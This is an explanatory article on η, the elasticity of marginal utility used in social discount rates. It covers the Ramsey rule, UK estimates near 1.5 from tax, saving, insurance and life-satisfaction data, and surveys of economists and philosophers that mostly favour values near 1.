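# The elasticity of marginal utility in social discounting: official values, UK estimates and expert surveys

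## What does η measure, and how does it enter a discount rate?

The elasticity of marginal utility, which economists usually write as η (eta), measures how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people grow richer. Many governments use it to calculate a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they reduce the weight of future costs and benefits. They need such a rate to compare, for example, a flood barrier that will protect a town for a century with a road that pays for itself in ten years. In a growing economy, a higher η generally means a higher discount rate and less weight on distant benefits.

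The Green Book, HM Treasury's guidance on appraising public projects and policies, uses the symbol μ for η. The Treasury has long set it at 1. Estimates from UK data are nearer 1.5, while surveys of economists have medians near 1. In June 2026, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, recommended 1.25. The differences between these values matter most over long horizons. If consumption grows at 2% a year, raising η from 1 to 1.5 cuts the present value of a benefit fifty years away by about two-fifths.

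### Definition and the isoelastic form

Let U(c) stand for the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c pounds' worth of goods and services in a year. Marginal utility, U′(c), is the extra wellbeing from one more pound. U″(c) is the rate at which that extra wellbeing changes as c rises, and it is negative, because each further pound adds less than the one before. The elasticity is

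η = −c·U″(c) / U′(c)

The minus sign makes η positive. η is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. If η is 0, an extra pound is worth the same to everyone.

In principle η could differ between a poor person and a rich one. Nearly all applied work assumes that it does not, and uses isoelastic utility, a function for which η is the same at every level of consumption:

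U(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) when η ≠ 1

U(c) = ln c when η = 1

The logarithm is the limit of the upper formula as η approaches 1. In both cases marginal utility is c^(−η), which is the only property of the utility function that affects a discount rate.

Under the logarithmic form, equal percentage gains in income add equal amounts of wellbeing. Going from £10,000 a year to £20,000 adds as much as going from £50,000 to £100,000. When η is above 1, doubling the richer person's income adds less wellbeing than doubling the poorer person's. At η = 2, it adds one-fifth as much in this example.

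A constant η is a convenient assumption that becomes less plausible as the gap in consumption between people widens. Spackman (2011), in *Government discounting controversies*, accepts it as a reasonable approximation within one country, noting that average UK income in the ninth decile was only about three times that in the second. He is more doubtful about comparisons between the richest and poorest countries, with good reason. If one person consumes 100 times as much as another, an extra pound to the poorer person is worth 100 times as much at η = 1 and 10,000 times as much at η = 2.

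### What a value of η implies for a transfer

Candidate values of η are easier to judge when the gap in consumption is smaller. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra pound to the richer person is worth 2^(−η) as much as an extra pound to the poorer.

This ratio also determines how much waste a redistributive policy can involve and still raise total welfare. The American economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket, because some is lost to administration or reduced output along the way. Taking a pound from someone twice as rich lowers their welfare by 2^(−η) times what a full pound would add to the poorer person's. The transfer therefore raises total welfare as long as the share lost is smaller than 1 − 2^(−η).

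| η | Worth of an extra pound to the richer person, relative to the poorer | Largest share of a transfer that can leak away | Pounds the richer must gain to justify £1 taken from the poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 58% | 2.38 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 65% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% | 4.00 |

These figures hold for small transfers; a large one would narrow the gap between the two people and change the ratio along the way.

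The last column reverses Okun's experiment, with money going from poor to rich, and this case leads directly to discounting. Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, imagines a policy that takes a dollar from John and gives a larger sum to Croesus, who consumes twice as much. Suppose people agree that Croesus must gain at least four dollars for the policy to be acceptable, which corresponds to η = 2. Now suppose John is alive today and Croesus lives 35 years from now, in an economy growing at 2% a year. Consumption doubles over that time, so Croesus is again twice as rich. An investment that costs John a dollar must therefore pay at least four dollars in 35 years, a return of 4% a year. The example assumes no impatience, so the whole 4% comes from reluctance to take from a poorer person to give to a richer one.

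### From a sum of utilities to the Ramsey rule

The general formula takes a few more steps, which Freeman and Groom set out in full. Start with social welfare as a sum of each year's utility, in which c_t is average consumption per person in year t:

W = Σ e^(−δt) · U(c_t)

Here δ is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing is discounted only because it comes later. Gollier sets it at zero between generations, arguing that being born later is no reason for someone's wellbeing to count for less. Others choose a small positive number.

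Consider a small project that costs p pounds per person today and returns b pounds per person in year t. It changes welfare by

−p·U′(c_0) + e^(−δt)·b·U′(c_t)

The project just breaks even when this expression is zero, which means that

p / b = e^(−δt) · U′(c_t) / U′(c_0)

The right-hand side is the present value of one pound received in year t. With isoelastic utility the ratio of marginal utilities is (c_t/c_0)^(−η). If consumption grows at a steady rate g, then c_t/c_0 = e^(gt), and the present value becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t). A pound therefore loses value at the yearly rate

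r = δ + ηg

This is the Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey, who published the reasoning behind it in 1928. Ramsey was asking how much a nation should save, and in his setting r was also the return on capital. A government appraising projects can use the right-hand side alone, as the rate at which society should be willing to trade consumption now for consumption later, even if the economy is not saving the ideal amount. Economists call a discount rate obtained this way a social time preference rate, in contrast to one based on market returns.

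The derivation assumes that the project is too small to alter the growth path, that everyone knows g in advance, and that the distribution of consumption within each year stays fixed.

The product ηg is the wealth effect, the part of the discount rate due to future people probably being richer. The next table shows ηg alone, with δ set to zero.

| η | Wealth effect at g = 2% | Value today of £100 in 50 years | Wealth effect at g = −1% |
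|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | £37 | −1.0% |
| 1.25 | 2.5% | £29 | −1.25% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | £22 | −1.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | £14 | −2.0% |

At 2% growth, raising η by 0.25 adds half a percentage point to the discount rate. At 1% growth it adds half as much, and with no growth η has no effect, so how much a dispute about η matters depends on the growth forecast.

The last column shows what happens if consumption shrinks by 1% a year. Future people are then poorer than people today, so an extra pound is worth more to them, and aversion to inequality becomes a reason to invest. A higher η therefore lowers the discount rate. A high η reflects concern for whoever has less, not indifference to the future, and it raises the discount rate only if future people are expected to be richer.

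### Uncertain growth

Uncertainty about future growth gives η a second effect, which lowers the discount rate. This happens because a fall in consumption raises the value of an extra pound by more than an equal rise lowers it. If consumption in some future year is equally likely to be 50% above or 50% below today's level, expected consumption is unchanged, but an extra pound in that year is worth on average a third more than a pound today if η = 1, and more than twice as much if η = 2. Economists call this property of marginal utility prudence. It leads people to save more when their future income is less certain, which is known as precautionary saving.

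To obtain a formula, suppose that yearly growth in the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and that one year's growth carries no information about the next. Averaging marginal utility over the possible outcomes gives r = δ + ηm − ½η²σ², the version in both Gollier and Freeman and Groom. Expected consumption itself grows slightly faster than m, at g = m + ½σ². Rewriting the rate in terms of g gives

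r = δ + ηg − ½η(η + 1)σ²

Gollier puts the volatility of annual growth in income per head in the western world at around 3% over the last century or so. With σ = 3%, the correction is 0.09 percentage points at η = 1, 0.13 at 1.25, 0.17 at 1.5 and 0.27 at 2. In his own example, where η = 2 and mean log growth is 2%, the discount rate falls from 4% to 3.82%. Using UK consumption data from 1948 to 2024, Freeman and Groom find a reduction of 0.16 points at η = 2. They report that economists generally consider an adjustment of that size too small to matter in practice. With g at 2% and σ at 3%, raising η would lower the overall rate only if η were already above 21.

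That reassurance depends on good and bad years tending to cancel out. Gollier also considers a case where they don't, in which growth will be either 2.33% a year for ever, with 90% probability, or −1% a year for ever, with 10% probability. Average growth is 2%. With δ at zero and η at 2, the discount rate for a certain benefit is 3.98% over one year but only 0.29% over a hundred. A payment of $1,000 a century from now is worth $9 today if the economy grows and $7,389 if it shrinks, so the unlikely bad case accounts for almost all of the expected value. With η at 1, the rates are about 2% over one year and 1.02% over a hundred. Doubling η therefore roughly doubles the one-year rate but cuts the hundred-year rate by more than two-thirds. The example is deliberately stark, since a permanent decline is much worse than a run of recessions, but it shows that a higher η can lower the discount rate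 over very long horizons.

### One number with three meanings

η represents three attitudes. In the leaky-bucket example, it is aversion to inequality between people alive at the same time. In the Ramsey rule, it is aversion to unequal consumption over time, and 1/η measures how readily people shift consumption between years when the interest rate changes. In the correction for uncertain growth, it is aversion to risk. Someone with an even chance of consuming £20,000 or £40,000 would be equally happy with a certain £28,300 if η = 1, or £26,700 if η = 2.

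For the three interpretations of η to coincide, social welfare must be a plain sum of utilities across people and dates, with each uncertain outcome weighted by its probability, and the same isoelastic utility function must apply throughout. The curvature of that function then determines every trade-off between people, between years and between possible outcomes.

Gollier gives a moral reason to accept the condition. He asks people to judge a policy from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be or which generation they will belong to. Inequality between John and Croesus then becomes a risk that the judge faces, so attitudes to inequality and risk should match. He concludes that coherence requires using the same degree of inequality aversion to discount future benefits as to weigh gains to rich and poor people today.

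In *Siblings, not triplets*, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 3,000 people about risk and about income inequality across space and over time, and found that their answers on the three were only weakly correlated. A 1997 American survey by Barsky and colleagues, cited by Freeman and Groom, found similar averages for risk aversion (roughly 4) and aversion to fluctuations over time (roughly 5), but the two attitudes were essentially unrelated across individuals. Answers to such hypothetical questions are noisy, which alone weakens correlations. The results still undermine the practice of measuring one attitude, such as private willingness to bear risk, and using the result as if it were another. They do not refute Gollier, whose argument concerns how an impartial judge ought to reason.

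The theory also does not require the condition. Some models, such as those with Epstein–Zin preferences, give risk and timing separate parameters. Prioritarians, who hold that a gain in wellbeing matters more when it goes to someone badly off, apply a further concave function to U, so the social value of a pound falls faster as consumption rises than η alone implies.

Economists disagree about whether η should carry any of that extra moral weight. Partha Dasgupta, who treats η as an ethical quantity, observed that if δ is close to zero, η has to represent all the ethics of distribution between generations, which is a lot for one number to capture. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn likewise concluded that "η is being overworked". Spackman replies that governments do not generally use η for so much. In his view, it should reflect only that an extra pound adds less wellbeing to a richer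 person, and should not give a poor person's wellbeing more weight than a rich person's. He points out that few people would think it fair to move a patient up a surgical waiting list for being poor, regardless of medical or social need. His example is persuasive about access to public services, but less obviously so about money, since most tax systems already take more from the rich.

Freeman and Groom treat η as a judgement about social value that observed behaviour can inform but not settle. They use a separate symbol, ε, for the elasticity behind welfare weights, which count a pound to a poorer person for more than a pound to a richer one. They recommend the same value for ε and η, but describe this as a simplifying convention, not as a finding that the two attitudes are identical. The distinction matters when measuring η, because income tax schedules provide evidence about attitudes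 to inequality between people, saving behaviour about attitudes to consumption over time, and insurance purchases about attitudes to risk.

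## Why do UK data point to about 1.5?

The figure of about 1.5 comes from Groom and Maddison (2018), *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*. They inferred η from four kinds of behaviour: how governments tax income, how households adjust their consumption to interest rates, how they spend money on food, and how much insurance they buy. They then added a published estimate from surveys of life satisfaction and took a weighted average. Every estimate is above 1, but the main income tax estimate carries about 85% of the weight in the headline average and so accounts for most of its apparent precision.

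### Income tax

The tax method assumes that governments set income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing. John Stuart Mill proposed this principle, known as equal sacrifice, in 1848. If Y is income before tax and T(Y) is the tax due on it, then

U(Y) − U(Y − T(Y)) = k

where k is the same at every income. Differentiating with respect to income gives

U′(Y) = (1 − MTR) · U′(Y − T(Y))

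Here MTR is the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra pound that goes in tax. With isoelastic utility this becomes 1 − MTR = (1 − ATR)^η, where ATR is the average tax rate, the share of total income that goes in tax. Taking logarithms,

η = ln(1 − MTR) / ln(1 − ATR)

Suppose the first £10,000 of income is tax-free and the rate on everything above it is 30%. Someone earning £30,000 pays £6,000, so their average rate is 20% and their marginal rate is 30%. The implied η is ln 0.70 / ln 0.80, or 1.60. The same hypothetical tax system implies a different η at other incomes.

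| Income | Tax | Average rate | Marginal rate | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £3,000 | 15% | 30% | 2.19 |
| £30,000 | £6,000 | 20% | 30% | 1.60 |
| £60,000 | £15,000 | 25% | 30% | 1.24 |
| £200,000 | £57,000 | 28.5% | 30% | 1.06 |

With no tax-free allowance, the marginal and average rates would be equal and η would be exactly 1 at every income. When the marginal rate is higher than the average rate, the formula gives a value above 1. The method's rejection of 1 therefore follows almost directly from UK income tax being progressive. The table also shows that no single η matches every row, so a system with only a few tax bands cannot fit the theory exactly.

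The estimate therefore depends on how much weight each earnings band gets. Groom and Maddison used official data on 134 bands over nine tax years between 2000 and 2010. Weighting the bands equally gave an estimate of 1.27, while weighting each by its number of taxpayers gave 1.515, with a standard error of 0.047. The second estimate is better because the first counts a small group of very high earners as much as a band containing far more people. Both treat employees' National Insurance contributions as a tax. Leaving these out raises the weighted estimate to 1.63.

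A longer series, from 1948 to 2007, covers a single worker on the average production wage. The implied η averages 1.45 over the period. It fell after the Second World War as the gap between marginal and average tax rates narrowed, then stabilised. A model that allows for slow drift in tax policy gives a long-run level of 1.57, with a wide 95% interval of 1.09 to 2.07.

One argument for using taxes is that politicians have to defend them to voters, so taxes reveal more about society's view of inequality than private choices do. But governments also set tax rates to raise revenue, limit avoidance, preserve incentives to work and satisfy interest groups. Nobody can check whether taxpayers' sacrifices are equal, because measuring them requires already knowing the utility function.

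The tax method also does not match the Ramsey rule, which assumes that society wants the largest possible sum of utilities. Leaving incentives aside, a government with that aim would tax the rich until incomes were equal, not impose the same loss of utility on everyone. The tax method therefore estimates the curvature of utility under a different principle of justice from the one behind the Ramsey rule.

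### Saving and interest rates

The second method estimates η from how consumption responds to interest rates. A higher rate rewards people for postponing consumption, but they postpone less if they strongly dislike uneven consumption. Rearranging the Ramsey rule gives g = (r − δ)/η, which economists call an Euler equation. If the real interest rate rises by one percentage point, consumption should grow 1/η percentage points faster.

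Groom and Maddison estimated η from quarterly UK data for 1975 to 2011. They compared growth in consumption per person, excluding durable goods, with the Bank of England's base rate after inflation. The coefficient on the interest rate was 0.631, which implies an η of 1.58, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.99.

Some economists prefer this method because, like discounting, it concerns choices between present and future. Its main weakness is that it assumes households can borrow and save as much as they like at the going rate. A family that cannot borrow will spend more when its pay arrives, whatever the interest rate. National totals also mix changes in saving with changes in the population's age and family structure. Earlier UK studies found that the relationship shifted over time, as one would expect during a period of oil shocks, high inflation and financial deregulation. Groom and Maddison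 tested for a break in 1993 and, to their surprise, found none.

Other UK data give very different estimates. In a survey of the evidence, Freeman and Groom cite a 1994 study of household spending by Blundell and colleagues that implies an η of about 1.3, and a 2020 study of mortgage borrowers by Best and colleagues that implies about 10. The estimate of 10 reflects decisions peculiar to mortgages and is not a serious candidate for use in public policy. Still, the spread is much wider than the interval around 1.58 would suggest.

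### Food and insurance

In 1959 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch showed how to obtain η from the demand for a single good. His method works only if the satisfaction people get from that good does not depend on what else they consume, a condition called additive preferences. Then

η = κ(1 − wκ) / ε

where κ is the percentage rise in demand when income rises by 1%, and w is the good's share of spending. ε is the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1% and people receive just enough extra income to make up for it.

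Groom and Maddison applied the method to food, using annual data from 1964 to 2010. Their basic estimates were 0.393 for κ, 0.147 for w and 0.106 for ε, which give an η of about 3.5. When they built Frisch's condition into the statistical model, they got 3.57, with a standard error of 2.19. The 95% interval runs from below zero to nearly 8, and they concluded that the method is not useful for the UK.

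The statistical test did not reject additive preferences, although studies of this kind usually do. Earlier British work on food had not tested the condition. Testing matters because the formula tends to produce plausible values, between 1 and 3, even when preferences are not additive, as Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer pointed out in 1980.

The insurance method, which George Szpiro developed in the 1980s, treats η as aversion to risk. Insurance costs more on average than it pays out, so only people who dislike risk will buy it. If W is wealth and λ is the insurer's mark-up as a share of claims, the amount insured is

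I = W(1 − λ/η)

With a mark-up of 50% on insurance, someone whose η is 1 insures half of their wealth, and someone whose η is 2 insures three-quarters. Groom and Maddison could not observe the amount insured, so they used total claims and assumed that the chance of a claim stayed constant. They estimated η at 2.19 (standard error 0.24) from data on UK wealth and on insurance other than life and health cover.

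That standard error is surprisingly small for a regression whose degrees of freedom imply only ten observations. The formula also assumes that customers know their chances of a loss. Someone who overestimates the danger will buy more cover, which raises the estimated η. Freeman and Groom cite research on car and home insurance by Barseghyan and colleagues (2013), who found that distorted probabilities explain much of what looks like risk aversion. The figure of 2.19 may well be too high for this reason.

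### Life satisfaction

The remaining estimate comes from how happy or satisfied people said they were, rather than from their behaviour. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used six large surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. In these data, η measures how quickly satisfaction levels off as income rises.

The study limited its sample to people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a fairly good guide to their usual income, and excluded those whose income was unusually high or low for their circumstances. It then controlled for age, sex, education, marital status and employment, and estimated the η that best fitted the survey answers. The six surveys gave values between 1.19 and 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26 and a 95% interval of 1.16 to 1.37. Separate estimates by sex, age and education were also close to 1.26, and such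 agreement is rare in this literature.

The method assumes that a step from 5 to 6 on the survey scale is the same gain in wellbeing as a step from 8 to 9. If people near the top need a larger gain to raise their score, reported satisfaction flattens out faster than true wellbeing as income rises, and the estimate of η is too high. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this, but correcting for it lowered the combined estimate only to 1.24. The correction is small because income has a modest effect on satisfaction. In the German data, a roughly fourfold increase in income raises someone's score by one point out of ten, and the scale is unlikely to be badly distorted over so short a distance. The correction also relies on further assumptions, including that random variation in true wellbeing is equally large for happy and unhappy people.

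Groom and Maddison used a single existing estimate, 1.32, from the British Household Panel Survey and did not reanalyse the surveys themselves. The survey asked people to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The estimate uses only the order of the answers, without assuming equal steps between ratings. Its 95% interval, 0.99 to 1.65, just includes 1.

### How the average comes to 1.5

The average combines six estimates, two of them from the tax method. A fixed-effects average assumes that all six estimate the same true value and differ only by chance. It weights each by the inverse of its squared standard error, so an estimate with half the standard error counts four times as much. The last column below applies this rule to the published figures.

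| Evidence | Estimate of η | Standard error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax, 2000–2010 | 1.515 | 0.047 | 85% |
| Income tax, 1948–2007 | 1.573 | 0.481 | 1% |
| Saving and interest rates | 1.584 | 0.205 | 4% |
| Food demand | 3.566 | 2.188 | under 0.1% |
| Insurance | 2.187 | 0.242 | 3% |
| Life satisfaction | 1.320 | 0.168 | 7% |

The result is 1.528, with a 95% interval of 1.443 to 1.613. A random-effects average instead allows the true value to differ between methods and estimates the centre of the distribution of those values. It reduces the weight on the recent tax estimate to just under two-fifths and gives 1.594, with an interval of 1.362 to 1.827.

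These intervals are too narrow because standard errors capture only random variation, not the chance that a method's assumptions are wrong. The standard error of 0.047 for income tax measures how closely the tax bands fit the formula, but doesn't account for the possibility that governments were never trying to equalise sacrifice.

The conclusion that η is above 1 is more robust than the precise value. Without the recent tax estimate, the fixed-effects average is 1.60, with an interval of 1.38 to 1.82. Without the insurance estimate, the highest of the reasonably precise ones, both the fixed-effects and random-effects averages are 1.51. Leaving out both estimates gives about 1.44, with an interval of roughly 1.20 to 1.69. *Non-identical Quadruplets* (Groom and Maddison, 2013), an earlier version of the research, did not include insurance and also estimated η at about 1.5.

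Groom and Maddison argued that the choice of method hardly matters in the UK, based on a test of whether all the estimates could share one true value. The test gave a p-value of 0.076, which means that differences at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the true values were equal. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so they could not reject equality.

But failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. Two of the six estimates are so imprecise that they are compatible with almost any plausible value. The insurance estimate alone accounts for about three-quarters of the total disagreement and is nearly three standard errors above the life-satisfaction estimate. Choosing these two for comparison after seeing the results exaggerates the conflict, but the gap between them is hardly evidence that the methods agree.

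Equal averages would not prove that the methods measure the same attitude, as the survey by Barsky and colleagues illustrates for risk and time. Groom and Maddison also left out surveys that ask about these attitudes directly. In the survey by Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues, the median values were between 3 and 5 for risk, between 2 and 3 for inequality and 8.8 for inequality over time. Groom and Maddison suggest that the hypothetical questions may have distorted the answers. That is a fair reason for caution, but leaving these surveys out means that the methods agree only within the evidence Groom and Maddison included.

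### The discount rate that follows

Groom and Maddison calculated the UK discount rate implied by their estimate, keeping the Green Book's other assumptions of the time: growth of 2% a year and a δ of 1.5%, which included an allowance for catastrophes. With η at 1.5, the rate is 1.5% + 1.5 × 2% = 4.5%, compared with the official 3.5%.

They then allowed for growth that is uncertain and persistent, so that a bad year makes further bad years more likely. Persistence strengthens the downward effect of uncertainty at long horizons. In their model the very long-run rate is

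r = δ + ηg − ½η²σ² / (1 − φ)²

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock to growth and φ is the share of it that carries over to the next year. Using UK consumption from 1949 to 1998, smoothed with a five-year moving average, they estimated σ at about 0.75% and φ at 0.86. The last term is then 0.33 percentage points, and the rate falls from 4.5% to 4.17%. Without smoothing it falls only to 4.39%. The official rate at the time fell to 1% for horizons of 300 years.

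The growth forecast affects the discount rate more than η does. With η at 1.5, annual growth of 2% gives a rate of 4.5%, which Groom and Maddison thought looked high for a rate that contains no premium for project risk. Consumption per person grew by only about 1.1% a year between 1830 and 2009. With growth at 1% and η still at 1.5, the rate starts at 3.0% and falls to 2.49%. Groom and Maddison advised the Treasury to raise η only as part of a wider review of the discount rate.

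### A larger set of studies

A much larger body of evidence gives a similar central value. Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income*, collected every American and British estimate they could find. They used 158 of the 168 studies, which contained 1,711 estimates. They dropped six studies that reported no standard errors and four laboratory experiments that looked far too precise because they counted each choice as a separate observation. The average was 1.61, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 2.05. They recommend 1.6 as a central value and suggest testing results at 1.2 and 2.0.

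This gives the other methods less independent support than the number of studies suggests. All but 20 of the estimates come from saving behaviour, so the average mostly reflects the strengths and weaknesses of the Euler equation. The British studies alone average 1.34, compared with 1.72 for the American ones. The average also falls from 1.89 in studies published before 2000 to 1.11 in later ones. None of these differences was statistically significant once Acland and Greenberg considered them together, but the fall over time is large enough to justify caution about the overall figure.

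An average can also mislead if researchers or journals suppress unwelcome results. Acland and Greenberg doubt that this has happened much. More than half of the estimates from saving behaviour are statistically insignificant, 14% are negative and 26% are above 5, so unusual results do get published. They also calculated that it would take about 100 unpublished studies, all with values of 4 or all with values of −1, to move the average to the edge of its interval.

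Neither argument rules out bias, since journals can publish many strange results and still prefer others. Freeman and Groom cite a 2015 analysis in which Tomáš Havránek corrected 2,735 estimates of the response to interest rates for selective reporting. His corrected range for households that own financial assets implies an η of about 2.5 to 3.3.

The way researchers average the results may explain part of this gap. Saving studies usually estimate 1/η, and small values of 1/η produce large and very uncertain values of η. Suppose two studies estimate 1/η with the same standard error, and one finds 1 while the other finds 0.2. By the usual approximation, the standard error of η is 25 times larger in the second study, so inverse-variance weighting gives its estimate of η = 5 only 1/625 of the weight of the first study's estimate of η = 1. If Acland and Greenberg converted standard errors in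 this way, their average leans towards low values.

Evidence on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death implies a lower η. In the standard model, this amount depends on the utility of being alive divided by the marginal utility of money. When income rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by η%, and being alive is worth at least as much as before. The amount people will pay should therefore rise by at least η%. It rises by only about 0.6%, which implies an η below 0.6. Acland and Greenberg set this result aside because the model reduces the psychology of death to a calculation about wealth. The objection is reasonable, but the models behind the insurance and food estimates are hardly more realistic.

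Freeman and Groom's 2026 review, the most recent synthesis, also finds a wide spread. Estimates from national tax systems mostly lie between 1 and 2, while those from foreign aid are often below 1, probably because voters care less about people abroad. Laboratory lotteries with small stakes give 0.3 to 0.5, and Raj Chetty's 2006 study of labour supply gives about 1. Freeman and Groom accept that the pooled UK figure of about 1.5 is strong evidence for a value above 1, but they do not adopt it, partly because several of its components measure private attitudes to risk and saving.

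## What values do surveyed experts recommend?

Surveys of economists mostly give lower values for η than the UK data do. The largest set of answers comes from *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), which examined why economists disagree so much about discount rates. Martin Weitzman's 2001 survey had asked only for the rate itself, and answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Drupp and colleagues asked for each component of the rate separately. For η, the median and the most common answer were both 1, and the mean was 1.35.

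### A survey of economists

Drupp and colleagues identified 627 potential experts who had each written or co-written at least one relevant article in a leading economics journal since 2000. Between May and November 2014, 185 gave numerical answers, and 173 gave a value for η. Drupp and colleagues asked respondents to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects across generations, and to give single numbers that would hold as global averages over more than 100 years. The question on η was only the words "Elasticity of the marginal utility of consumption" and a space for the answer.

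The survey did not define η, so respondents decided for themselves what it meant. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) later published the economists' comments in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, and these show how differently they read the question. One relied on introspection and thought 1.5 to 2 probably reflected aversion to inequality. Another took a number from a 2003 statistical study and stressed that it did not measure concern about inequality within a generation. A respondent who answered 0 had misread η as the percentage rise in utility from a 1% rise in consumption, and believed that extra income adds nothing once people have met their basic needs. In the Ramsey rule, an η of 0 means almost the opposite, that an extra pound is worth as much to the rich as to the poor.

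Answers ranged from 0 to 5, so they could lie much further above 1 than below it, and a minority of high answers pulled up the mean. For example, five answers of 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2.75 have a median of 1 and a mean of 1.35. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the survey's mean and median, because the standard deviation of 0.85 gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 1.22 to 1.48. That interval describes the average opinion of economists like those who replied, not the likely range of η itself.

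The choice between the median and the mean depends on how much the high answers should count. If all the experts prefer values closer to their own, no other value can beat the median in a majority vote. Raising one answer from 3 to 5 increases the mean but leaves the median unchanged. The mean therefore gives more influence to a well-informed minority with high values, but also to careless answers. With growth of 2% a year and δ at zero, the median implies a discount rate of 2% and the mean a rate of 2.7%. A benefit of £100 in fifty years is worth £37 today using the median, or £26 using the mean.

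### The discount rate experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues also asked the experts what discount rate they would recommend for benefits that are certain. The median was 2%, and 77% of respondents included 2% in the range they would be comfortable recommending. Putting the median δ, η and g into the Ramsey rule gives a similar rate, 2.1%, but applying the rule to each expert's own answers gives a much higher figure.

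| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| η | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| δ | 0.50% | 1.10% |
| g | 1.60% | 1.70% |
| Ramsey rule applied to the three figures above | 2.10% | 3.40% |
| Ramsey rule applied to each expert separately | 3.00% | 3.48% |
| Discount rate experts recommended | 2.00% | 2.27% |

The median δ and median η can together imply a lower discount rate than most experts' own answers do. Suppose three experts all expect growth of 2%. The first chooses a δ of 0 and an η of 1, which gives a rate of 2%. The second chooses a δ of 0 and an η of 2, and the third a δ of 2% and an η of 1, both of which give 4%. The median δ is 0 and the median η is 1, which together imply a rate of only 2%.

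In the survey, only 36 experts recommended exactly the rate their own answers implied. Most recommended a lower one. Ordinary year-to-year volatility in growth lowers the rate too little to explain this gap, although several experts mentioned uncertain growth as a reason. At η = 1, the correction for uncertainty equals the variance of growth, so lowering the rate by one percentage point requires a standard deviation of 10% a year. Among the 97 experts who recommended less than their answers implied, the median volatility needed to close the gap was also 10%. A more realistic volatility of up to 3.6% could reconcile the answers of only seven of them.

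Drupp and colleagues suggest that some experts had larger risks in mind, such as a sudden economic collapse. Others favoured discount rates that decline over time, or expected environmental goods to become scarcer and more valuable. Experts who commented on environmental scarcity recommended rates almost a percentage point lower than those who did not. Some experts instead recommended higher rates than their answers implied, often because public projects use money that could earn a higher return elsewhere. A few rejected the whole approach and preferred, for example, to set physical limits on environmental damage before comparing costs and benefits.

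These differences make the survey weaker evidence for any particular η. Experts whose ηg was one percentage point higher recommended a discount rate only 0.15 points higher on average, whereas the Ramsey rule implies a full point. η on its own had no statistically significant relationship with the recommended rate. The experts' broad agreement on 2% therefore shows support for that rate but not for an η of 1, even though an η of 1 produces a similar rate.

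### Philosophers' answers

Economists have no special training in ethics, so Nesje and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written about discounting. They identified 46 and received replies from 29 between October 2016 and April 2017. Almost all of the 29 wrote comments, but only 15 gave any numbers and only ten gave a value for η. The mean of those ten values was about 1.4 and the median was 1.25. They did not differ significantly from the economists' values, although with only ten philosophers a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. The philosophers gave significantly lower values for δ, with a median of zero among the 14 who answered.

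The philosophers answered separate questions about δ and η, as the economists had. Nesje and colleagues took the median of each value among the ten philosophers who answered both questions, which gave η = 1.25 and δ = 0.075%. None of the ten gave that combination. Freeman and Groom mistakenly describe it as the philosophers' median choice of a pair of values for a climate-economy model.

If respondents had been asked to choose η and δ as a pair, they could have chosen them for the discount rate they produce, without having a firm view on how quickly marginal utility falls, because a higher η can make up for a lower δ. At 2% growth, the philosophers' medians give a rate of 2.58%, almost the same as the 2.5% from the economists' medians of η = 1 and δ = 0.5%. The similarity depends on growth, since the rates are 0.075% and 0.5% respectively if consumption stops growing. Respondents asked for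 η alone can't offset one value against the other in this way, at least if they consider each question separately.

Nesje and colleagues used both sets of medians to calculate the social cost of carbon in an updated version of DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and climate. The social cost of carbon is the value of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. For 2020, it was $219 with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'. The two medians for η differ by a quarter, but the difference in δ offset this, so both sets led to nearly the same climate policy.

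The result also depends on where one takes the median. Nesje and colleagues ran the model with each philosopher's pair of values and then took the median of the ten resulting policy paths. That path came from three philosophers who had all chosen δ = 0 and η = 2, and its social cost of carbon was $112, about half as much. A summary of philosophers' opinion could therefore reasonably report an η of either 1.25 or 2.

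The only philosopher who commented on η recommended 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate damage, and 1.5 for everything else.

### The 2026 survey

Freeman and Groom ran a survey that anyone could answer for their review of the Green Book discount rate. They advertised it on social media and through professional societies, wrote to university departments and sent it to academics they had invited to join expert panels. The Treasury sent it to government departments. Unlike the 2014 survey, it asked about discounting in the UK. Respondents judged whether the Green Book's δ of 0.5%, η of 1 and g of 2% remained valid for a ten-year project, then recommended values of their own.

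| Group | Share who said the values were no longer valid | Median η recommended |
|---|---|---|
| UK academics | 69% of 26 | 1.0 |
| Recruited through social media | 67% of 21 | 1.0 |
| Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis | 67% of 15 | 1.1 |
| Invited experts | 50% of 12 | 1.4 |
| Government | 80% of 15 | 1.0 |
| All | 67% of 89 | 1.0 |

Fewer people recommended values than answered the yes-or-no question. Freeman and Groom report that 68 people, including nine invited experts, recommended a δ. They give no exact count for η, but the numbers were similar.

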